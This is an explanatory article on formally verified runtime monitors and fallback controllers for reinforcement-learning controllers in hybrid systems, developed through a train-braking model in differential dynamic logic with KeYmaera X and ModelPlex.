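# Verified runtime monitors and fallback controllers for reinforcement learning in hybrid systems

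## Learned controllers, physical motion and the logic that describes both

Verified runtime monitors and fallback controllers are safeguards for software that steers a physical machine, such as a car, train, robot or aircraft. A runtime monitor is a small program that checks each of the software's actions while the machine is running. If an action fails the check, a fallback controller, usually a simple and cautious one, acts instead. "Verified" means that a machine-checked mathematical proof ties the check to a safety property, for instance that a train never passes the point where it must stop. The method is most useful when the steering software is produced by machine learning, because nobody wrote down the rules it follows and they can't easily be worked out afterwards. The logic behind the method and most of the tools come from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Karlsruhe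 Institute of Technology.

### Why a learned controller needs protection

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. At each step the learner observes the state of its surroundings (for a train, position and speed), picks an action (brake, accelerate) and receives a numerical reward, which the designers set high for outcomes they want, such as speed or low energy use. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. In Q-learning, a simple form of the method, the learner keeps a table estimating this total for every state-action pair and corrects the estimates from the results. It has to try an action to correct its estimate, so every learner has to explore, which means taking some actions whose consequences it does not yet know.

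A reinforcement learner controlling a real train needs protection during training because exploration can cause a crash. A large penalty for crashing does not prevent the first crash, since the learner finds out about the penalty by crashing. Training in a simulator removes that danger, but the finished policy may still be unsafe. It has learned to collect reward in the states it met, and nothing in training rules out a disastrous action in a state it seldom or never met. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, ran ordinary Q-learning on a toy version of adaptive cruise control, in which a car must follow another without hitting it. They tested the resulting policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those in which even full braking would have ended in a crash. After 1,000 training steps, the policy crashed from 10,644 of these states, and training for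 100,000 steps only reduced that number to 10,492. This was a crude learner on a coarse grid of states, and a better algorithm would presumably do better.

Platzer (2019) points out in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a policy may perform worse when protection starts only after training, because a monitor then overrides some of its actions, which never happened while it was learning.

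Testing cannot provide the missing assurance, at least for the rarest and worst failures. If a vehicle gets through any given mile without a failure with probability R, it gets through n miles with probability Rⁿ, so n failure-free miles support a claim of reliability R with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock used this formula with the death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. They found that showing with 95% confidence that cars meet this rate would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years of driving round the clock with 100 cars at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same 100 cars.

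Fleets have grown since then. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. By the company's own comparison, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That mileage is good evidence about the more common kinds of crash. For deaths, the total is only now close to the minimum that Kalra and Paddock calculated, and it came too late to inform the decision to put the cars into service. The total is also evidence only about the software that drove those miles, and a controller that keeps learning is, strictly speaking, a new one after every update.

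A proof covers every state that satisfies its assumptions, including those that no test reached. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and writing that model requires a language that can describe both software and physical motion.

### Hybrid systems and hybrid programs

A hybrid system is one in which discrete decisions by software interact with continuous physical motion, as in a train controlled by software. The physical part of the system is called the plant. Differential equations describe the plant by giving the rate at which each quantity changes. For example, x′ = v means that the position x changes at speed v. Hybrid programs are written in a very small programming language that is ordinary except that it includes such equations. The language has seven constructs, in which α and β stand for programs, θ for an arithmetic expression and Q for a condition.

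| Construct | Written | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | `x := θ` | x takes the value of θ at once; nothing else changes |
| Arbitrary assignment | `x := *` | x takes some real value, no matter which |
| Test | `?Q` | the run continues if Q is true and is void if Q is false |
| Choice | `α ∪ β` | either α or β runs |
| Sequence | `α; β` | α runs, then β |
| Repetition | `α*` | α runs any number of times, possibly none |
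| Differential equation with domain | `{x′ = f(x) & Q}` | x changes at the rate f(x) for any length of time, possibly zero, but only while Q holds |

A run that fails a test is excluded from the program's possible runs, rather than ending in an error or crash. Tests therefore restrict the choices that the other constructs leave open. For example, `u := *; ?(−B ≤ u ≤ A)` means "let u be any number between −B and A". The domain Q of a differential equation works like a test that applies at every instant, including the first, so the equation cannot run if Q is false at the start.

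Choice, repetition, arbitrary assignment and the length of a continuous motion are all nondeterministic, meaning the program neither fixes which possibility occurs nor assigns probabilities to them. Platzer gives two reasons for this design. First, nobody knows exactly what the car in front will do, so an accurate model has to leave it open. Second, even when the designer does know the behavior, as with their own controller, a less specific model is often simpler to prove safe and covers many controllers at once. A programmer can always make a nondeterministic program more definite by adding tests, but cannot make a deterministic program nondeterministic again.

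### A train that must stop in time

The running example is a train that must stop before a point e on its track, the end of the stretch that the network's scheduler has assigned to it. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, write the model in four lines, where ∧ means "and":

```
Init   ≡  A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ x + v²/(2B) ≤ e
Ctrl   ≡  (a := −B) ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e); a := A)
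Plant  ≡  t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
Safe   ≡  x ≤ e
```

The train has position x, speed v and acceleration a. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and at most T seconds pass between decisions. In the figures that follow, A = 1 m/s², B = 2 m/s² and T = 1 s.

Plant sets a clock t to zero, then lets position change at the rate v, speed at the rate a and the clock at the rate 1. The domain t ≤ T limits each run of the plant to at most T seconds before the controller decides again. There is no minimum, so the model covers a controller that decides again after 0.3 seconds as well as one that takes the full second. The condition v ≥ 0 prevents a braking train from reversing.

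Ctrl chooses between two branches. The left branch sets the acceleration to −B and has no guard, so braking is always allowed. The right branch sets the acceleration to A, but only if a guard based on the stopping distance holds. A train braking at rate B from speed v takes v/B seconds to stop and averages v/2, so it covers v²/(2B) metres. If it first accelerates for one full cycle, it covers vT + AT²/2 metres and reaches speed v + AT, then needs another (v + AT)²/(2B) metres to stop. The guard requires the sum of these two distances to fit between the train and e. It uses the full T because the controller may not run again sooner.

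At 10 m/s the train needs 25 m to stop. If it first accelerates for one second, it covers 10.5 m, reaches 11 m/s and then needs another 30.25 m to stop, for a total of 40.75 m. With 50 m left, the train may therefore accelerate or brake. With 30 m left, the guard is false, so every run through the accelerating branch is discarded and the train can only brake.

Init lists what must be true at the start. It fixes the signs of the constants and requires that the train could still stop without passing e if it braked immediately. Without this stopping condition, the safety claim would be false. For example, a train moving at 20 m/s needs 100 m to stop, so no controller can keep it from passing e if e is 50 m away. Safe requires only that the train not be past e, so a train that never moves satisfies it.

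With 50 m to go, Ctrl permits two actions and does not choose between them. A nondeterministic controller of this kind is called a control envelope. It permits the actions that the proof covers, and a learner can choose among them. Feng and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to find a train controller that is fast, economical and comfortable within the envelope, and Fulton and Platzer point out that a safety proof does not usually identify the most efficient of the safe actions. The envelope also keeps the learned policy itself out of the proof, which is often the only practical option. ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, uses a policy that a computer optimised in advance. According to Platzer, writing that policy as a hybrid program would have taken about half a trillion cases.

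An envelope may be stricter than is needed for safety. For example, the one above excludes coasting at constant speed, which is often safe. Feng and colleagues also give a version in which the train may choose any acceleration between −B and A, again subject to a guard.

### All runs and some run

Researchers state and prove claims about hybrid programs in differential dynamic logic (dL), which adds two operators to ordinary logic over the real numbers. The box, `[α]P`, means that P is true after every run of the program α. The diamond, `⟨α⟩P`, means that P is true after at least one run. At 10 m/s with 50 m left, `⟨Ctrl⟩(a = A)` is true because the controller may accelerate, but `[Ctrl](a = A)` is false because it may also brake. With 30 m left, the controller must brake, so `⟨Ctrl⟩(a = A)` is false and `[Ctrl](a = −B)` is true. Each operator can be defined from the other, because P is true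 after every run exactly when no run ends with P false.

The safety claim for the train puts the four lines together:

```
Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe
```

The formula means that if the train starts in a state that satisfies Init, it is not past e after any number of control cycles, whichever permitted action the controller picks in each cycle and however long each cycle lasts, up to T. The box refers only to the state in which a run ends, but this covers every moment of the journey, because the differential equation may stop at any instant and the repetition after any round. The formula must be valid, meaning true for all values of x, v, e, A, B and T, so one proof covers every such train on every such track. The proof is usually done in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

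With a diamond instead of the box, the claim would be nearly worthless, because it would mean only that the train can end up on the right side of e. That is true even of a controller with no guard on acceleration, as long as it sometimes brakes.

Monitoring requires the diamond because the monitor checks one chosen action at a time while the train is running. It must determine whether that action is permitted, which means that some run of Ctrl leads from the state before the decision to the state after it. A box would require all runs of Ctrl to end in the chosen action, so wherever the envelope permits two actions, it would reject both.

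A box formula is trivially true if the program has no runs, whereas a diamond formula requires at least one run. If the braking branch is deleted from Ctrl, the safety formula remains valid, but with 30 m left the controller has no permitted action. The model then has no run to check, although a real train would still be on the track. Fulton and Platzer's learning algorithm therefore assumes that the set of permitted actions is never empty. The train model meets that assumption because it allows braking in every state.

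Runs missing from the model can cause problems for monitoring even when they don't affect safety. Plant, taken literally, has no run in which a train stands still for a second with its brakes on. Further braking at zero speed would make v negative, so the equation cannot continue. The safety claim still holds, because a stationary train does not approach e. But a monitor that compared the observed motion, including the clock, with the model would raise a false alarm at every halt until someone added a case for standing still.

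### From the proof to the learner

The proof shows that every action inside the envelope is safe. It also provides a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every control cycle preserves. A method called ModelPlex derives the monitors from the verified program, along with a proof that they are correct. The monitors are arithmetic formulas that contain no programs or differential equations, so software can evaluate them quickly in every cycle. A controller monitor checks the chosen action before the machine carries it out, and a model monitor checks whether the last observed change of state could have come from the verified model. Nearly all the reasoning takes place before the machine moves, and the monitors use sensor readings to check the few facts that nobody can prove in advance.

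When the controller monitor rejects an action, the fallback controller takes over, as in the older Simplex architecture. The fallback must also lie inside the envelope; for the train, it is full braking. The learner can then optimize its reward among the actions that pass the monitor, both during and after training, and its mistakes cause delay or discomfort.

Suppose the learner chooses to accelerate when the train is moving at 10 m/s, 30 m before the end point e. The monitor rejects the action because the guard requires 40.75 m. The fallback brakes, and the train stops after 25 m, 5 m short of e. This outcome depends on the brakes delivering 2 m/s² and the position reading being correct, and the proof assumes both.

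## Proving that the permitted actions are safe

The safety claim for the train covers any number of control cycles, so a proof cannot go through the cycles one by one. It uses induction instead. Someone has to find a loop invariant, a condition Inv that makes three formulas valid:

```
Init → Inv
Inv → [Ctrl; Plant] Inv
Inv → Safe
```

The condition Inv must hold at the start, every control cycle must preserve it, and it must imply safety. By induction, Inv then holds after any number of cycles, including zero, so the train is safe each time. We don't need to reason about repeated cycles because the middle formula concerns only one, but that formula must hold from every state that satisfies Inv, even states the train can never reach.

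The safety condition x ≤ e is too weak to serve as the invariant. A train 10 m before e at 20 m/s satisfies it, but even with full braking the train covers 19 m in the next second and ends up 9 m past e. A usable invariant must also exclude states from which full braking can no longer stop the train by e.

Feng and colleagues use Init itself as the invariant Inv, so Init → Inv is trivial. Init consists of the signs of the constants, which stay fixed during a run, and the stopping condition x + v²/(2B) ≤ e. Inv → Safe holds because v²/(2B) is never negative when B is positive, so the stopping condition implies x ≤ e. The harder step is to show that a control cycle preserves the invariant.

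### One control cycle of the train

If the train braked from now on, it would stop at x + v²/(2B). The invariant therefore means that this point is not beyond e.

The proof first takes the program apart, using the axioms of differential dynamic logic. `[α ∪ β]P` is equivalent to `[α]P ∧ [β]P`, so braking and accelerating each need their own proof. `[α; β]P` is equivalent to `[α][β]P`, which separates the decision from the motion that follows. `[?Q]P` is equivalent to `Q → P`, so the proof of the accelerating branch may assume the guard. What remains is a claim about constant acceleration for some time t between 0 and T. In that time the stopping point moves from x + v²/(2B) to:

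```
braking:       x + vt − Bt²/2 + (v − Bt)²/(2B)  =  x + v²/(2B)
accelerating:  x + vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/(2B)
```

While the train brakes, its stopping point does not move, because the terms with t cancel. Braking therefore preserves the invariant from every state that satisfies it, so it needs no guard.

While the train accelerates, the stopping point moves forward the whole time, since every term with t grows. It gets furthest at the end of the longest possible cycle, when t = T. The invariant survives the cycle if the stopping point is still no further than e at that moment:

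```
x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e
```

This is the guard on the accelerating branch. A weaker guard could let the train reach a state where it can no longer stop in time, and a stronger one would forbid some acceleration that the invariant allows.

At 20 m/s the train needs 100 m to brake. If it accelerates for one more second, it covers 20.5 m, reaches 21 m/s and needs another 110.25 m to stop, for a total of 130.75 m. With 130 m left, it is still safe but must brake, and it stops 30 m short of e. If it accelerated for that second instead, it would have 109.5 m left and would pass e by 75 cm even with its brakes fully on. With 131 m left, it may accelerate. One second later it has 110.5 m left, which is less than the 142.5 m the guard requires at 21 m/s, so it brakes and stops 25 cm before e.

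### Differential equations without a usable solution

The calculation above used a formula for the train's position and speed at time t. An axiom of the logic justifies this by letting us replace a differential equation with its solution. The claim must then hold for all t ≥ 0 at which the motion has not yet left its domain. The axiom applies when the solution is an expression in real arithmetic. Platzer considers it hopeless to expect such solutions for more serious equations.

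Air resistance is enough to cause trouble. Suppose it slows the braking train further, so that v′ = −B − kv² for some constant k > 0. The solution for v involves a tangent, which real arithmetic lacks. A differential invariant makes the solution unnecessary. The idea is to work out how fast a quantity changes, straight from the equations:

```
(x + v²/(2B))′  =  x′ + v·v′/B  =  v + v(−B − kv²)/B  =  −kv³/B
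```

The domain guarantees v ≥ 0, so this rate is never positive. The quantity x + v²/(2B) can't increase, so if it was at most e when braking began, it stays at most e. In general, p ≤ c remains true for a constant c if it is true at the start and p′ ≤ 0 wherever the domain holds. This is induction again, with the derivative in place of the single control cycle.

Some true claims need more than this rule. Suppose a vehicle approaches e at a speed equal to the distance left, so that x′ = e − x. The distance h = e − x then shrinks at the rate h′ = −h and never reaches zero, but its derivative is negative, so the rule can't prove h ≥ 0. Proofs of this kind add a variable to the differential equations, called a differential ghost, that is used only in the proof. Another common step is a differential cut, which proves an auxiliary fact about the motion and adds it to the domain for use in the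 rest of the proof.

In *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance*, Panja and Platzer (2026) turn the ghost argument into ready-made proof rules. The rules require that h′ ≥ η(h) for a locally Lipschitz function η, which roughly means that the steepness of η is bounded near every point. If h starts no lower than a solution z of the one-variable equation z′ = η(z), it never falls below z. For the approaching vehicle, η(z) = −z works because a solution of z′ = −z that starts at or above zero stays at or above zero.

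Differential invariants and control barrier functions are both special cases of these rules. Control engineers use barrier functions to construct safe controllers, but the safety of such a controller depends on the chosen function being valid, and Panja and Platzer point out that engineers often use unverified candidates. Existing numerical checks can also give wrong results because of rounding. With the new rules, barrier functions can be part of the same proof as the rest of the hybrid program.

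Platzer reports a completeness theorem showing that every true arithmetic invariant of a differential equation can be proved in differential dynamic logic, and every false one disproved. Finding the invariant and carrying out the arithmetic are separate tasks.

### The arithmetic at the end of the proof

Once the axioms have removed all programs and differential equations, only formulas about real numbers remain. Many contain quantifiers, the phrases "for all" and "there exists". Quantifier elimination is an algorithm that turns such a formula into an equivalent one without them. For the accelerating train, the remaining condition is:

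```
∀t (0 ≤ t ≤ T → x + vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/(2B) ≤ e)
```

Given v ≥ 0 and positive constants, quantifier elimination can reduce this formula to the guard, which does not contain t. If every variable is quantified, the result is "true" or "false", so validity in real arithmetic is decidable, as Alfred Tarski showed. No such procedure exists for whole numbers with addition and multiplication.

The worst-case running time of quantifier elimination grows doubly exponentially with the number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists", as in 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where raising n by one squares the result. In practice, higher-degree polynomials and additional variables also slow it down. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that computes control envelopes automatically and calls quantifier elimination many times. On one test problem, the tool had not finished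 after 20 minutes, but it finished in 26 seconds when it simplified formulas at every intermediate step. The train is an easy case, and fully symbolic proofs work best on systems this simple.

### Safety proofs about a model that cannot run

A safety formula can be valid but useless. The axiom for tests replaces `[?Q]P` with `Q → P`, which is true whenever Q is false, regardless of P. A controller consisting only of a test that always fails therefore satisfies every box formula vacuously, as logicians say, and so does any model whose assumptions contradict each other.

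The remedy is to also prove the diamond formula `Inv → ⟨Ctrl⟩true`, which means that the controller has at least one run from every state satisfying the invariant. The train passes this check because it may always brake. Kabra and colleagues include the same requirement in their definition of an envelope, where at least one action's guard must hold wherever the invariant holds.

Including the plant in the check exposes more gaps in the model. `Inv → ⟨Ctrl; Plant⟩true` is false for the current train model because Init doesn't constrain the sign of v. The plant can't start from a negative speed because its domain requires v ≥ 0, so the safety claim is vacuous there. This is harmless for a train that never reverses, but the model leaves that assumption unstated. Kabra and colleagues list v ≥ 0 among the assumptions of their version. A stricter check, which requires some run to last the full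 T seconds, also exposes the missing case of a train at rest with its brakes on.

A proof can mislead without being vacuous. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) describes a mistake that lets the environment adapt to a bad controller. In its example, a car must stop for obstacles. The model sets a new obstacle position in every cycle, under the reasonable assumption that the car can still brake in time.

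The train example reproduces this mistake if the model chooses a new e at the start of every cycle, subject to x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, and the controller accelerates whenever another second of acceleration won't take the train past e. At 20 m/s with 100 m left, this controller accelerates. The train then has 79.5 m left but needs 110.25 m to stop, so on a real track it can no longer stop in time. In the model, however, the next e must be at least 110.25 m ahead, so the end point moves farther away. The condition x ≤ e is then a loop invariant, and the proof succeeds. The diamond check gives no warning, because the model has many runs.

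The other mistake that Selvaraj and colleagues address is making assumptions that are too strict. If the model only allows situations in which the car is braking anyway, the proof establishes nothing about the controller's own decisions. Their paper proves two theorems that give conditions on how the assumptions must relate to the loop invariant. When a model meets these conditions, neither mistake can lead to a successful safety proof. They tested the conditions in KeYmaera X on a faulty and a correct version of the driving controller, and the conditions worked as intended on both. The conditions also help in the search for an invariant by showing when a candidate is too weak.

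These checks catch only particular errors. No formula can prove that the model describes the intended machine, so someone who knows the machine still has to read the model.

### What KeYmaera X does and what its user does

KeYmaera X carries out proofs of this kind by computer. Its core, which is under 2,000 lines of code according to Platzer, contains the axioms word for word and the mechanism for substituting concrete programs and formulas into them. Every proof step must pass through this core. The search procedures, the invariant generator and the user interface lie outside it, so an error in them can make a proof fail but cannot turn a false formula into a theorem. Researchers have confirmed the soundness of the underlying calculus in two other theorem provers, Isabelle/HOL and Coq.

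The user also has to trust software outside the core. KeYmaera X calls Mathematica or Z3 for real arithmetic, and nobody has verified either of these large programs as a whole. In some cases a solver can supply a witness, a set of polynomials that the prover can use to confirm the answer by simple algebra. Platzer says this works in practice for problems of medium complexity. For harder problems, the proof depends on the solver being right.

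A larger assumption is that the model fits the real system. Mitsch (2018), in *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover*, warns that the guarantees hold if it does, and that otherwise "all bets are off". Platzer gives the example of a verified model of a ball in a file named bouncing-ball.kyx, and points out that renaming the file car.kyx does not make any car safer.

The user writes the model and usually supplies the loop invariant. The prover can then do much of the rest automatically. It breaks the programs into parts, solves simple differential equations, searches for differential invariants and passes the arithmetic to a solver. If the automatic proof fails, the user can add facts about the design, such as the fact that a braking train's stopping point does not move. Users can save successful proof steps as a tactic, a small program that repeats them on a similar model, and can combine proofs about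 components into a proof about the whole system.

For most projects, the invariant and the guards are the hardest part. According to Kabra and colleagues, engineers are good at listing a machine's possible actions and describing its general shape, but most first designs are wrong about when each action is safe and need repair before a proof succeeds.

### Computing the envelope automatically

CESAR, a tool by Kabra and colleagues, fills in these conditions automatically. The user supplies the assumptions, the possible actions, the differential equations and the safety condition, and leaves the invariant and the guards blank. In the train example, the blanks are the stopping condition and the guard on each of the two branches.

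The method treats control as a game in which the controller picks actions to try to stay safe, while an opponent decides how long each cycle lasts and when the game ends. The best possible invariant is the set of all states from which the controller can win. An action's best guard holds wherever one cycle of that action is certain to keep the machine inside this set. Differential game logic, which extends differential dynamic logic to two players, can express both the invariant and the guards exactly. A monitor could not use them in this form, because in every control cycle it would have to solve a game with unlimited rounds.

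CESAR therefore replaces the game with one that is easier to solve and at least as hard for the controller to win. If the controller can win the harder game from a state, it can also win the original from that state. For the train, the harder game allows only braking. Braking cycle after cycle is the same as braking without interruption, so the repetition can be removed, and solving the equations gives the stopping condition. One further calculation gives the guard for acceleration. These are the familiar two formulas, with < in place of ≤ because Kabra and colleagues require the train to stop strictly before e. CESAR found them in 14 seconds, and KeYmaera X checked the proof in another 9 seconds.

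This envelope is also the most permissive one for the two actions, because if full braking can't keep a train safe, no mixture of braking and acceleration can. To prove this formally, Kabra and colleagues compare two copies of a model, one that always takes the supposedly best action and one that can take either action, and show that the second never does better.

Other machines have no single action that is safe forever. In one test problem, a robot in a corridor with a bend can only move left or down, and moving down forever is safe only in the vertical part. For such cases, CESAR lets the fallback switch actions a limited number of times. With one switch, the horizontal part becomes safe too, provided the robot can't cross the whole width of the corridor in a single control cycle and miss the turn.

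Kabra and colleagues tried CESAR on eight problems. It solved each in under a minute, and KeYmaera X confirmed all eight results. The researchers showed that six of the envelopes were optimal, although they did the optimality tests by hand. The other two problems have differential equations without arithmetic solutions, so CESAR had to approximate, and these envelopes may be stricter than necessary.

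The tool handles only models in which the controller chooses from a fixed list of actions and gets another turn within T seconds. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. Its algorithm attaches to each part of a game a formula for states from which the controller can still win. Additional conditions ensure that the controller always has a permitted action. The algorithm guesses an invariant for each loop and checks every guess before using it.

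The newer algorithm solved five problems that CESAR could not express, taking 21 to 233 seconds on each. In one of them, the train's controller chooses when to intervene instead of running at least once every T seconds. Without a minimum time between interventions, the controller could win by intervening infinitely often, so that time never advances and the train never reaches e. Kabra and colleagues rule this out by requiring each round to last at least one second.

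The two tools took about the same time on CESAR's own test problems. The new algorithm solved 17 of 25 problems in which a quadcopter had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, and it reached the 20-minute limit on the other 8. An older tool, NYCS, solved all 25, but it needs concrete numbers where the new algorithm accepts symbols such as A and B. Kabra and colleagues also chose examples with fairly simple motion, because computer algebra remains the bottleneck.

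For machines with many interacting quantities, numerical methods are much faster. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) uses such a method to compute the envelope, then checks the result with KeYmaera X. The check is needed because numerical tools round numbers and nobody has verified their code, so their results alone are not proof. The paper derives a proof rule that reduces safety for all time to two claims about one control cycle: the machine stays within the safe states throughout, and at least one permitted action is available again at the end.

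The sets of states are zonotopes, many-sided shapes whose opposite sides match. Proving that one zonotope lies inside another takes a lot of computation, and general quantifier elimination is impractical for this in high dimensions. A numerical solver therefore searches for a witness, a short list of numbers from which containment follows by a theorem, and KeYmaera X checks those numbers exactly. If rounding errors make the witness invalid, the check fails, so they cannot lead to a false proof.

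## Deriving a runtime monitor from the proof

The safety proof covers a train whose controller picks only permitted actions and whose motion follows the differential equations. While the real train is moving, a runtime monitor has to check whether both conditions still hold, using only the sensor readings and the learned controller's chosen action.

Checking only for a violation of the safety condition or the invariant raises the alarm too late for the fallback to keep the train safe. The safety condition, x ≤ e, is the easiest to check, but it fails only once the train has passed e. The invariant, x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, fails earlier. It holds in exactly those states from which full braking stops the train in time, so once it fails, the proof no longer covers the fallback.

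The train in the earlier example is moving at 20 m/s with 130 m left. If it accelerates for one more second, the invariant doesn't fail until the end of that second, when even full braking can't stop the train before e. The monitor should raise the alarm earlier, when the controller decides to accelerate, which the guard forbids.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016) raise a second objection in *ModelPlex*, the article that sets out the method in full. The invariant describes what the model's runs preserve, so checking it reveals little about whether the real machine behaves like the model. Suppose the brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². From 20 m/s with 140 m left, the train stops after 133.3 m and the invariant holds the whole way, so the check does not reveal that the brakes are a quarter weaker than the proof assumes. From the same speed with 120 m left, the train would pass e by 13 m, although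 the invariant held when it began to brake.

Platzer's course slides, *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, go through the safety claim part by part to identify what software can usefully check. If sensors can measure the initial condition, the software can check it before startup and prevent the machine from starting if it is false. The software can also check each control decision. The plant is a physical system with no source code to inspect, so the software can only compare its observed motion with the model.

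### When two observations fit the model

ModelPlex works with pairs of states. Let x, v, a and t be the train's position, speed, acceleration and clock at one observation, and x⁺, v⁺, a⁺ and t⁺ their values at the next. The pair fits the model if some run of the model leads from the first state to the second. Differential dynamic logic can express this with a diamond:

```
⟨(Ctrl; Plant)*⟩ Match
Match  ≡  x = x⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ a = a⁺ ∧ t = t⁺
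```

The variables with a plus do not occur in the program, so they keep the later observed values while the program changes x, v, a and t. The formula is true if at least one run ends with all four variables equal to those values. Mitsch and Platzer prove that, provided no other variable has changed, the formula is true of a pair of states exactly when the model has a run from the first state to the second.

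The formula would be a perfect monitor, but a computer on the train could not evaluate it within one control cycle. The computer would have to consider every number of cycles, every choice and every duration, and solve differential equations. Any formula that implies this one is also a correct monitor, so the prover searches in advance for one that contains only arithmetic.

The prover cannot prove the formula, because the formula is false for many pairs, such as one in which the train has jumped 500 m. The conditions that the prover leaves unproved are the ones that the real train must meet. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a case study of a safety model for self-driving cars (2023), describes the monitor as an unfinished proof, which the software completes at runtime by substituting measured values for all the variables.

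The algorithm keeps a list of goals, which at first contains only the diamond formula. It takes a goal from the list, and if the goal still contains a program, it applies one proof rule and puts the simpler result back. If the goal contains only arithmetic and is valid, the algorithm drops it, since there is nothing left to check on the train. If the arithmetic is not valid, the algorithm saves the goal to check at runtime. When the list is empty, the monitor consists of the saved goals joined by "and".

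### The train's controller monitor

Mitsch and Platzer go through the steps on a water tank, and the same steps work on the train. The first one removes the repetition:

```
⟨α⟩P → ⟨α*⟩P
```

If one round of α can reach a state where P holds, then so can some number of rounds. After each control cycle, the monitor therefore needs to compare only that cycle with the model.

The next rules take one round apart:

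```
⟨α; β⟩P    ↔  ⟨α⟩⟨β⟩P
⟨α ∪ β⟩P   ↔  ⟨α⟩P ∨ ⟨β⟩P
⟨?Q⟩P      ↔  Q ∧ P
⟨a := θ⟩P(a)  ↔  P(θ)
```

In the safety proof, which used the box, a choice became "and" because both branches had to be safe, and a test became an assumption. Under the diamond a choice becomes "or", because one matching branch is enough, and a test becomes a condition that has to be true. This is how the guard gets into the monitor. If Guard stands for the condition on acceleration, the goal is now:

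```
⟨a := −B; Plant⟩Match  ∨  (Guard ∧ ⟨a := A; Plant⟩Match)
```

The controller monitor compares the state just before a decision with the state just after it, when the train has not yet moved. It doesn't need the differential equation, and a further rule allows the prover to skip it. A differential equation may run for zero time, so if its domain H and the condition P both hold now, then `⟨x′ = f(x) & H⟩P` is true. Skipping the motion leaves the domain as a condition on the starting state. The clock is at zero by then, so t ≤ T holds automatically and only v ≥ 0 remains. A decision changes neither position nor speed, so the monitor can do without x⁺ and v⁺:

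```
v ≥ 0  ∧  t⁺ = 0
∧  (a⁺ = −B  ∨  (a⁺ = A ∧ x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e))
```

At 20 m/s with 130 m left, choosing to accelerate makes this formula false. The monitor therefore raises its alarm one second before an invariant check would, while the brakes can still stop the train in time.

The formula does not depend on how the controller reached its decision. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives an even shorter example for a car whose controller sets the velocity directly. The monitor is p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0. The controller must leave the position p unchanged, choose a velocity v⁺ that keeps p positive for a whole cycle of length T, and reset the clock. Software can check this for a neural network using only the values before and after the decision. The alternative is to verify the controller's own code, which limits the method to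 one programming language and requires an interactive proof for each controller.

### The train's model monitor

The model monitor compares states a whole control cycle apart, so here the prover has to deal with the motion. With constant acceleration a, the speed after s seconds is v + as and the position is x + vs + as²/2. The rule for differential equations uses this solution. It requires some duration S for which the domain holds at every moment up to S and the values at S match the observation:

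```
∃S ≥ 0 ( ∀s (0 ≤ s ≤ S → s ≤ T ∧ v + as ≥ 0)
         ∧ x⁺ = x + vS + aS²/2 ∧ v⁺ = v + aS
         ∧ a⁺ = a ∧ t⁺ = S )
```

The last equation gives the value of S, so the prover can replace S with t⁺ and drop "there exists". It also replaces a with a⁺. The phrase "for all s" takes a little more work. Since the speed changes at a constant rate, it stays at or above zero throughout the cycle exactly when it is at or above zero at both ends. Quantifier elimination finds such simplifications in general. The result for the train is:

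```
(a⁺ = −B ∨ (a⁺ = A ∧ Guard))
∧  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T  ∧  v ≥ 0  ∧  v⁺ ≥ 0
∧  v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺  ∧  x⁺ = x + vt⁺ + a⁺(t⁺)²/2
```

The first line checks the decision again, the second checks the clock and the domain, and the third compares the motion with the solution. A train that brakes for one second from 20 m/s should slow to 18 m/s and cover 19 m. With the weak brakes it slows only to 18.5 m/s and covers 19.25 m. Both equations in the third line are false, so the monitor reports the weak brakes after the first second, even on the run where the invariant never failed.

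An engineer could write these formulas by hand, but it is easy to make mistakes. Mitsch and Platzer warn against one such mistake, inferring t⁺ = 0 from the assignment t := 0 even though the clock keeps running after the reset. Another is checking the domain at only one end of the motion.

Platzer's slides give a subtler case, a bouncing ball whose monitor uses conservation of energy instead of a clock. In flight, 2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The same equation holds for the flight in reverse, so the monitor must also check that v⁺ ≤ v. Platzer concludes that monitors are "in desperate need of correctness proof". ModelPlex provides this proof because every step of the derivation is a proof step in KeYmaera X.

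### What a satisfied monitor guarantees

Mitsch and Platzer prove a theorem about each monitor. For the model monitor, the theorem requires that the model has been proved safe, the first observed state satisfies Init, and only monitored variables change. If every pair of consecutive observations up to some moment satisfies the monitor, then the train is safe and the invariant holds at that moment. This follows because each such pair is a run of the model, and these runs join end to end into one long run that starts in Init. The safety proof covers every such run.

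For the train, the assumption about unchanged variables means that e, A, B and T stay fixed. If the scheduler might move e during the journey, the monitor can include e⁺ = e as another condition. Mitsch and Platzer show that the theorem still holds with such additions, and that variables with no bearing on the model or on safety, such as the temperature of the water in the tank, may change freely.

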